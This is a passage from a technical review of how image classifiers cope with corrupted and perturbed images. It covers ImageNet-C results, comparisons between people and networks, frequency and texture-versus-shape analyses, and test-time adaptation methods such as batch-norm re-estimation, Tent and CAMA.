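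A consistent advantage for large networks would not show that redundancy was the cause. A larger network could use its extra units to detect features that a smaller one misses, rather than to duplicate information. It may also have more layers, different connections and better clean accuracy, any of which could lower its mCE. To isolate redundancy, researchers would have to vary how many units carry the same information while keeping the design, training images and clean accuracy fixed. They would also have to measure how correlated the units' errors are under each corruption, since averaging cannot remove shared errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich did neither, and they qualified their redundancy explanation with "apparently".

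One of their unsuccessful experiments is closer to a test of averaging. They cut ten views from each image (the four corners, the centre and the mirror image of each), ran them all through ResNet-50 and averaged the predictions. Accuracy improved, but mCE improved no more than the gain in accuracy would explain. One would expect this if a corruption causes similar errors in all ten views. But the views overlap and go through the same network, so the experiment provides little evidence about the units inside it.

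### Answers that change between frames

On ImageNet-P, networks often changed their predictions after alterations that barely affect what a person sees. ResNet-18's top-ranked class changed between neighbouring frames of a scaling sequence 15.6% of the time, or between four and five times in 31 frames. ResNet-50's rate was about 11%.

Networks that were more robust to corruption were not always more stable. VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). In the translation sequences, VGG-19 was also slightly more stable than ResNet-50. The multiscale networks did well on ImageNet-C but were not noticeably more stable than ordinary ones.

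Batch normalization had mixed effects. It slightly improved VGG-19's flip rate under perturbations, from 66.9 to 65.1, but worsened its score based on the top five classes, from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that batch normalization made the network less robust to perturbations, but only the top-five score supports this.

The two kinds of robustness can diverge because a small perturbation changes the prediction only if the image already lies close to a class boundary, whereas a severe corruption can move an image much further. They can also improve together, as they did in the larger DenseNets and ResNeXts. The biggest gain in stability came from adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to a clean image and an adversarially perturbed copy. It cut the flip probability of a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet-P by 41%, even though other researchers had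 already defeated it with adversarial attacks.

### People and networks on the same distorted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich called the networks "decidedly subhuman" but did not test any people. Other researchers had begun testing people two years earlier.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, paid 15 people on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell ten breeds of dog apart. Participants had unlimited time and could look at labelled examples while they answered. Excluding one person who scored 8%, they averaged 92.9% on clean pictures. The distorted pictures had Gaussian noise or blur at five strengths. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, as is usual, the strongest noise was about twice as strong as the strongest in ImageNet-C.

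People were more accurate on both distortions than all three networks tested (VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50). They were still more accurate after Dodge and Karam trained the networks further on the same kind of distortion. The errors of people and networks were only weakly correlated. Under heavy distortion, networks without the extra training assigned most images to one or two breeds.

Two features of the design probably widened the gap. The extra training used only 250 photographs, very few for a deep network. The scoring also rewarded varied guesses. Each picture appeared first at its strongest distortion, and a correct answer counted for all milder levels. After a wrong answer, the picture was shown again at the next level down. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would score 10% at the strongest level but 41% at the mildest, after five attempts, while a network that gave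 the same answer every time would score 10% at every level.

In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), Dodge and Karam moved the experiment into a laboratory. Eight people saw each picture for a tenth of a second, too briefly to move their eyes, and chose among eight easy categories such as flamingo and elephant. They got 99.3% of clean pictures right and were far more accurate on distorted pictures than networks trained only on clean ones. Networks further trained on the distorted pictures came close to human accuracy except at the strongest levels of distortion. The easier categories may have helped the networks, since colour alone might identify some of the animals.

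Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, covered far more distortions. They collected 82,880 responses to twelve kinds of altered image, with five or six people in most experiments. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern intended to limit feedback in the brain and so make the comparison with feed-forward networks fairer. Participants chose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog or chair, and the researchers pooled each network's ImageNet classes into the same 16. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledged that their way of pooling the classes was not the best, which may have lowered the networks' accuracy somewhat.

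People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. As the images got worse, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. For example, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image with strong noise.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

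Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks based on ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted images, using far more images than Dodge and Karam had. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on. A network with this design could therefore recognise objects in heavy noise if it was trained on that noise.

Training a network on one kind of noise did not help it recognize images with another kind, even when the two looked much alike to people. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to the chance level of 6.25% on images with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on uniform noise did just as badly on salt-and-pepper noise.

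Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on all the distortions in this experiment except one of the two kinds of noise. Each did well on everything in its training set but got only 11% to 14% right on the noise it had not seen, while a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

These networks share one design and have the same number of units, so differences in which noise they tolerate come from the weights they learned, not from the size of the code. The result supports the ImageNet-C rule against training on the test corruptions.

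### More training images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, using 85,120 responses. Twelve of the sets came from the 2018 experiments, and the other five included sketches and silhouettes. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, though people again saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time.

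| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 56.6 | 0.176 |
| ResNet-50, larger training set | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

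CLIP learned from images paired with text, and Noisy Student learned largely from labels another network produced. Geirhos and colleagues found that training set size had the largest effect on accuracy. They cautioned that large training sets may already contain some of the test conditions, such as greyscale or low-contrast images.

A rough comparison also suggests that ResNet-50 gained more from extra images than from extra units. Wide ResNet-50, which has twice as many feature maps in the middle of each block, was only 0.7 points more accurate than ResNet-50. Training the ordinary ResNet-50 on 940 million images raised accuracy by 11.8 points without adding any units to its hidden layers. Extra width helped more in networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Making their layers four times as wide raised accuracy from 59.6% to 67.7%. We cannot tell from accuracy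 scores whether the additional images also changed how ResNet-50 spread information over its units.

Classifiers with similar accuracy could still make errors on different images. *Error consistency* measures how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what chance would produce. It equals (o − e) / (1 − e), where o is the share of images on which they agree and e is the share expected from their accuracies alone. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate would agree on 90.5% of images by chance, so agreement at that rate gives a consistency of zero. Noisy Student had the highest accuracy in the study, but its errors were only slightly more consistent with people's than AlexNet's were.

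The networks' errors were much more alike. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had an error consistency of 0.74, although their designs differ, while ResNet-50 and a copy trained on stylized images had a consistency of only 0.44. On pictures reduced to their edges, the two figures were 0.68 and 0.10. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training set but fail on other images.

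## Which image features networks depend on

Networks can learn shortcuts that a person would not notice, so a corruption that removes one may leave the object easy for people to recognise. Researchers have looked for these shortcuts by separating coarse detail from fine detail, and texture from shape.

### Coarse and fine detail

The *spatial frequency* of a striped pattern is the number of times it repeats across the image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a pattern that changes smoothly from dark to light and back once has a low frequency of one cycle. Columns of pixels that alternate between dark and light make 112 cycles, the highest frequency such a picture can hold. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns with different frequencies, directions, positions and strengths, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the low frequencies make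 up the broad areas of brown and green, and the high frequencies make up the single hairs and blades of grass.

Both low and high spatial frequencies help to predict an image's label. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. When only low frequencies remained, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but a network classified more than 30% of them correctly. Accuracy was above 50% when only high frequencies remained, although a person could see almost nothing in those pictures. Because these networks were trained on filtered pictures, the experiment shows only that fine detail is informative, and an ordinarily trained network might not use it.

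### Adding one frequency at a time

To find out what ordinary networks are sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added a single stripe pattern to every test image. For an image X, the altered image is

X + r·v·U

where U is a stripe pattern whose squared pixel values sum to 1, v is the strength, and r is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each colour channel. They measured the network's error with one pattern, then repeated the test with other frequencies and directions. Plotting these error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre, gives a *Fourier heat map* of the network's weak points.

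The ImageNet tests used patterns with a strength of 15.7, which is a typical change of 0.07 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, when spread over 224 × 224 pixels. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some patterns cut its accuracy below 30%. At a strength of 24, or about 0.11 per pixel, some patterns cut its accuracy below 10% even though the objects remained recognisable.

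The next step was to sort the corruptions by frequency. Subtracting the clean image X from its corrupted version C(X) leaves the change that the corruption made. The high-frequency share of that change is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

where H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Fog and contrast make mostly low-frequency changes, while many kinds of blur mostly alter high frequencies. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, but it counts as a high-frequency corruption in comparison with photographs, which are strongest at low frequencies. Suppose a photograph has a strength of 100 at some low frequency and 1 at some high frequency, and noise adds 5 to each. The noise changes the coarse pattern by 5% and completely swamps the fine one.

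### The cost of training on noise

Yin and colleagues compared three networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10-C. One had ordinary training, one was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one had adversarial training.

| Test images | Ordinary training: accuracy (%) | Noise training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 |
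| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 |

Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise by 24 points but lowered it on fog by 18 and on contrast by 25. Likewise, the heat maps showed that both special kinds of training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. When the researchers added random noise at only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either specially trained network. Their explanation is that training on noise makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on coarse detail, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

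Adversarial training raised average accuracy but worsened the mean corruption error (mCE) from 100 to 108, using the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet. The mCE averages the error on each corruption after dividing it by the baseline's error. The ordinary network misclassifies only 5% of the brightness images, so an error of 13% on them counts as a corruption error of about 255.

Results were similar on ImageNet photographs. Noise training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45% to 70%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on contrast.

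### Fog is more than a low-frequency pattern

Frequency alone does not explain how well a network withstands fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency stripes but worse at recognising foggy images. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest severity and from 74% to 46% at the strongest. They suggested that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs contain so much of their information at low frequencies.

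The formula for fog suggests another reason. Blending in a cloud also weakens the photograph, while adding random noise with the same frequencies does not. The contrast corruption preserves average brightness but weakens every other frequency by the same proportion, including those that carry fine detail. It counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs are mostly low-frequency.

On this account, training on reduced contrast should help with fog, and it does. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) started with networks trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, and gave one of them extra training on images with changed contrast. That network improved on fog, frost, brightness and some kinds of noise, but got worse on blur. Its error on uncorrupted images stayed at 11.8%.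 Contrast is one of the test corruptions, so part of the network's better average comes from training on a corruption it was tested on, but this can't directly explain the gain on fog.

### How firm the trade-off is

In the same experiments, extra training on Gaussian noise and blur lowered average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 32.5% but raised error on clean images from 11.8% to 13.2%. Clean error barely rose when Saikia and colleagues averaged the predictions of two networks, each trained further on noise, blur and contrast. This pair had 11.0% error on clean images and 29.0% on corrupted ones, compared with 10.9% and 39.1% for two networks with only the AugMix training. So the losses that Yin and colleagues measured may come from training on noise alone, and a broader mixture can avoid most of them.

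Yin and colleagues' own results support this. Training with the AutoAugment mixture, without its brightness and contrast changes, raised accuracy on all three of CIFAR-10-C's shot noise (to 78%), fog (to 95%) and contrast (to 95%) corruptions. They also trained networks on all the corruptions except one, at a single severity, and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was 90% on contrast and 91% on fog, at least as high as the ordinary network's.

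*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) disputes the stronger claim that noise training helps only against noise. It reports that well-tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise generalises to corruptions the network has not seen. This is compatible with the trade-off, since noise training in Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results also helped with glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, and raised average accuracy over twelve corruptions from 51% to 57% despite the losses on fog and contrast.

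In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added stripe patterns of every frequency to AugMix training. This cut the average CIFAR-10 error under stripes of a fixed strength from 28% to 9%, but cut the CIFAR-10-C error only from 10.9% to 9.9%. On the harder CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the only substantial losses at the highest severity were on contrast and impulse noise. Because a network can become far less sensitive to stripes but only slightly better on corruptions, a Fourier heat map is a poor guide to the size of any improvement. Soklaski and colleagues asked how reliable the Fourier view is and left the question open.

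### Texture and shape

Textures such as fur, bark and brickwork are local patterns that look much the same anywhere on a surface. Noise and snow easily disrupt these patterns but leave the object's outline visible. If networks recognise an elephant by its skin texture and people recognise it by its outline, that could explain why corruptions reduce networks' accuracy more than people's.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures whose texture and shape come from different categories. *Style transfer*, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, produced images such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled the cat "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. The full *cue-conflict* test had 1,280 pictures from 16 categories. Ten people saw each picture briefly and clicked on the category they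 saw, without being told to attend to shape or texture.

| Observer | Answers matching the shape (%) | Answers matching the texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither category. Even in this small group, a stronger preference for shape does not correspond to greater robustness. AlexNet chose shape almost twice as often as ResNet-50 but is less robust, with an mCE of 100 compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50.

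Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn outlines. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels ranked the correct class in its top five for 70% of photographs, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Stylized ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting from a collection of 79,434, so that texture would no longer predict the label. Outlines mostly survive in the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet. The small-patch network reached only 10% accuracy on it. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose shape in 81% of its cue-conflict answers, compared with 22% for one trained on the original ImageNet.

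They then tested ResNet-50s with four kinds of training on ImageNet-C. The last two columns of the table are corruption errors.

| Training images | Clean error (%) | mCE | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 23.9 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Stylized images | 39.8 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 |
| Both | 25.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Both, then photographs again | 23.3 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |

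The well-known improvement in mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 came from training on photographs and stylized images together. Training on stylized images alone gave a slightly worse mCE than ordinary training. The network trained this way misclassified 40% of clean images, far more than the ordinary network, but corruption raised its error by only about 21 points, compared with 37 for the ordinary network.

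The network trained on images restyled as paintings did much worse on blurred images, which is hard to reconcile with the texture explanation. Blur removes surface detail and leaves the broad outline, so a network that relies on shape should cope better. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the paintings had exposed the network to too many high-frequency patterns and made it rely on sharp edges.

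### Preferring shape without gaining robustness

Stylizing training images makes a network favour shape and also exposes it to a much greater variety of images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these two effects. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, using photographs plus various other images. Some networks learned from edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines without texture. Each network classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly.

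| Images used besides photographs | Shape answers on 100 cue-conflict images | Texture answers | Average accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps and stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

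Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the one trained only on photographs. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the preference for shape is a by-product. They found much the same with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. On 200 classes, adding edge maps to stylized training again increased shape answers and lowered accuracy on corrupted images, from 52.4% to 47.7%. Making a network prefer shape is therefore not enough to make it robust, though it could still help in combination with other things.

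A network may also learn useful features but give them little weight. Mummadi and colleagues adjusted only the scale and offset settings of the normalization layers in the network trained only on photographs, leaving its convolutional weights unchanged. They used images with one corruption at a time. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on Gaussian blur and from 67% to 81% on frost. This suggests that the filters an ordinary network learns can support much better recognition of blurred images than its accuracy implies. The results don't measure robustness to new corruptions, because the network was adjusted on the same corruptions used to test it.

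### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether networks prefer texture at all. They object that the "texture" in the cue-conflict pictures also carried colour and small shapes. A bottle texture, for example, was a photograph of many bottles side by side. The texture also covered the background, which gave networks more of it to detect. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

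Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Using a 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes. They weakened texture with an edge-preserving smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

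| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. The two ResNet-50s have the same number of units, so the jump from 28% to 62% comes from how they were trained. Which cues matter also depends on the task. Networks trained on satellite photographs relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

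The alterations differ in strength, which weakens the comparison between cues. By the researchers' measures, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. Comparing people with networks on the same altered pictures avoids the problem of unequal strength. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so that network still depended on surface detail far more than people did, whatever its main cue was.

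### Predicting which corruptions hurt

A corruption's spatial frequency only weakly predicts how much it lowers accuracy. In Yin and colleagues' tests on corrupted ImageNet photographs (ImageNet-C), an ordinary ResNet-50 was about as accurate on images with altered contrast (44%), a low-frequency corruption, as on images with Gaussian noise (45%). It did much better on JPEG compression (66%), which mainly affects fine detail. One reason is that the corruptions in ImageNet-C are not equally strong.

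Frequency better predicts which corruptions become easier or harder after noise training. Among the twelve corruptions tested, accuracy fell on all three that mostly alter low frequencies (brightness, contrast and fog). It rose on eight of the other nine and barely changed on zoom blur.

Reliance on texture predicts robustness less well. It correctly suggests that training on stylized images should help against noise, but it is wrong about defocus blur, and Mummadi and colleagues' edge-map networks show that making a network rely more on shape need not help at all. Reliance on local shape might explain why ResNet-50 has trouble with glass blur, which breaks up the parts of an object by jumbling pixels within small regions. However, the suppression experiment does not test that link, and shuffling squares of an image alters it very differently from glass blur.

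## What a fall in accuracy says about the representation

Researchers often use ImageNet-C scores as evidence about a network's internal representation, although error rates measure only its answers. The design of the test partly supports this use. The correct label stays the same, the network has not trained on the corruption, and all its weights, including those of the readout, are the same in the clean and corrupted tests. If the network labels a clean photograph of a dog correctly and a foggy copy wrongly, only its activations have changed, and the last activation vector must have moved from the region that the readout assigns to "dog" into the region of another class.

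A fall in accuracy alone does not establish whether the representation has lost the information that a picture shows a dog or kept it in a form that the original readout cannot use.

### When a displacement causes an error

Let h be the last activation vector for a clean image, y its correct class and k a rival class. The *margin* m is the correct class's lead over the rival:

m = (w_y − w_k)·h + b_y − b_k

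A corruption changes h to h + Δh. The constants b stay the same, so the lead becomes

m − (w_k − w_y)·Δh

and the rival overtakes the correct class when

(w_k − w_y)·Δh > m

Suppose the margin is 2 and the weight difference w_k − w_y has length 1. The product on the left is then the projection of Δh onto the direction that favours the rival class. Suppose also that fog and blur each move the activation vector by a distance of 5, but at angles of 78 and 60 degrees to that direction. The projection is then 1 for fog, so the correct class still leads by 1 and the network classifies the image correctly. For blur it is 2.5, so the rival leads by 0.5 and the network misclassifies the image. With 1,000 classes, the classification stays correct only if none of the other 999 classes scores higher than the correct one.

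A wide layer would tolerate large displacements if their directions were random. In a layer of 2,000 units, a random displacement of length 5 typically has a projection of only 5/√2000, or about 0.11, onto any one direction, so it would almost never overcome a margin of 2. Corruptions can overcome such a margin because they change many units in a coordinated way, and this change may happen to favour a wrong class.

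Under this condition, accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how far a code has moved. A network with a margin of 3 would still classify the image correctly with the same projection of 2.5, even though its activation vector moved just as far. A better corruption score can therefore come from a code that moves less or from classes that were further apart before corruption.

### Lost information and moved information

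Suppose a readout uses a single unit whose value on clean images is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and it outputs "dog" when the value is above zero. If fog adds 3 to every value, dogs give 4 and cats give 2. The readout then outputs "dog" for every image and its accuracy falls to 50%, but a new threshold at 3 would correct every error. If heavy blur instead sets the value to zero for all images, accuracy also falls to 50%, but no threshold can separate dogs from cats.

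Researchers can tell such cases apart by fitting a *linear probe*, a new linear classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network stays frozen. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) explains the reasoning for a different problem, networks trained on data spread across many users. If a probe succeeds where the original readout fails, the class information is still in the activations. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing, since a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible classifier would find.

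Information can also be lost inside the network. A corrupted picture may still show a dog clearly, but the early layers, whose filters suit clean images, may fail to pass on the information needed to recognize it. A new readout would not help then, but changing the early layers might. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that on corrupted images, retraining only the early layers can work better than retraining all layers or only the later ones.

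### Re-estimating batch-normalization statistics

Batch normalization can adjust a network to a corruption without labels. For each feature map, it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so that later layers receive values on the scale they were trained on. After training, the network normally keeps using the means and standard deviations computed from the clean training images.

Those stored values can be badly wrong for a corrupted image. Suppose a feature map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clean images, but a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in fog. Normalizing the foggy images with the stored values gives a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but the next layer was trained on inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalizing with statistics measured on foggy images restores those values.

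In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) made this correction in every batch-normalization layer and left all the learned weights unchanged. The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE) of three ResNet-50s. In the last column, the ordinary network used all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity for the correction, and the other two used 4,096.

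| Training | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, 8 corrupted images | mCE, thousands of corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Photographs and stylized images | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |

All 25 ImageNet networks from a standard software library improved as well, often by about 10 points. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found much the same in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. Their correction raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, and they report that a few images, such as 32, are enough.

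These gains are strong evidence that the corrupted images still contained usable information that the network had been processing badly, because the filters and the readout did not change. Schneider and colleagues drew the same conclusion and also suggested that changed means and variances explain most of the lost accuracy. Their figures for ImageNet-C don't support "most". The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images and 39.2% of corrupted ones correctly. Re-estimation raised the second figure to 50.7%, which recovers 11.5 of the 36.9 lost points, or a little under a third.

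Their case rests partly on a correlation. For each corruption and severity, they measured how far the activation statistics had moved from their clean values, using the Wasserstein distance. For two bell curves, its square is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. Error rose with this distance, and within a family such as noise or blur the relation was close enough to estimate accuracy on a new corruption without labels. But the distance still predicted errors after re-estimation, which suggests that it also tracks damage that the correction cannot repair.

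### How many images it takes

A few images give only a rough estimate of the new statistics. Schneider and colleagues therefore mixed the training mean μ_s with the mean μ_t of n corrupted images:

μ = (N·μ_s + n·μ_t) / (N + n)

The variance follows the same rule. The training statistics are weighted as if they came from N extra images. With N = 16, a single corrupted image has a weight of 1/17, but adapting to one image still lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. One image can be informative because a feature map contains a value for every position in the picture. Without the training statistics (N = 0), the network needed about eight images to match its original score, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32.

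The adapted scores are not comparable with ordinary ImageNet-C results, because in the standard test the network classifies each image alone. A fixed factory camera could collect hundreds of images with the same corruption, so the adapted score may be more realistic there. A phone app that receives one photograph from each user is closer to the standard test.

The correction also depends on the images sharing a corruption, since a mean taken over foggy, noisy and blurred images describes none of them well. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Error also stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are very hard for networks to classify.

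Re-estimation also failed to help networks trained on much broader data. For a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, it lowered mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same design first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, mCE went from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Training on large, varied datasets may produce networks whose activation statistics barely shift under corruption.

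However, batch normalization is not the underlying cause of the problem. ResNet-50s trained with two alternatives to it had mCEs of 72.0 and 72.4, slightly better than the ordinary network but much worse than the adapted one.

### Adapting by making predictions more confident

A method called Tent goes beyond re-estimation. It also adjusts the scale and offset that each normalization layer applies, in whatever direction makes the network's predictions more confident. The quantity it reduces is entropy,

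H(p) = −Σ p_k·log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. For two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Lowering entropy needs no labels, and it helps as long as the network's leading guess is usually right.

Entropy minimization can fail because a network can also reach zero entropy by giving every image the same answer with full confidence. Corruption makes this more likely because it already biases predictions towards a few classes. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) shows this bias on ImageNet-C images with the strongest fog, and proposes giving less weight to the over-predicted classes during adaptation.

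Tent, which adapts a network by making its predictions more confident, can help or harm depending on the normalization method. At severity 5 in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalization from 31.5% to 42.6%, but lowered the accuracy of one with group normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each image, from 30.6% to 25.1%. Adding a penalty on redundancy among the features raised the second network's accuracy to 50.7%. The penalty without Tent reached 49.1%, so most of the gain came from making the features less alike.

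Accuracy can also improve while confidence becomes less reliable. Nam and colleagues found that Tent tripled calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, when adapting a network to Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C.

### Compressed features in CLIP

CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, uses vectors from its text encoder as the readout instead of a fixed table of class weights. The encoder turns a phrase for each class into a vector, and the network chooses the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's feature vector. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction.

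Corruption pushes CLIP's image vectors closer together. In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between the vectors of clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.92 between those of images with severe Gaussian noise. Across the 15 corruptions, accuracy tended to fall more when the vectors moved closer together (r = 0.91). *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image vectors also turned away from the directions that the text vectors occupy. Both changes would reduce accuracy even if the image vectors still differed in ways useful for classification.

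Kang and Guo give a condition under which compression alone determines the network's prediction. Suppose every image vector lies within a distance ε of one shared direction, and one class leads all the others by ρ in cosine similarity at that direction. Moving a distance ε changes each similarity by at most ε, so the lead shrinks by at most 2ε. If ρ exceeds 2ε, the network gives every image the same label. This is similar to the margin condition, but applies to all images at once.

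The measured compression falls well short of this extreme. An average similarity of 0.92 implies a typical distance of about 0.29 from the shared direction, so one class would need a lead of more than 0.57. If any class had such a lead, accuracy on ten equally common classes would be 10%, but CLIP still classified 45% of the noisy images correctly. Compression biases the predictions, and Tent can then turn the bias into a collapse. Once the same class ranks first for every image, its average probability is at least e^(−H), where H is the average entropy. When H is 0.1, this lower bound is already 0.90.

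Kang and Guo tested seven vision-language networks, and Tent collapsed on at least some corruptions in six of them. Their method, CAMA, also rewards confident predictions but keeps the mix of predicted classes close to an estimate made before adapting. The table covers only the CIFAR-10-C corruptions on which Tent collapsed.

| Network | Accuracy before adaptation (%) | Accuracy with Tent (%) | Images that Tent gives its commonest label (%) | Accuracy with CAMA (%) |
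|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 43.7 | 23.1 | 80.1 | 70.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 73.8 | 44.2 | 60.7 | 86.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.1 | 12.1 | 95.8 | 58.3 |

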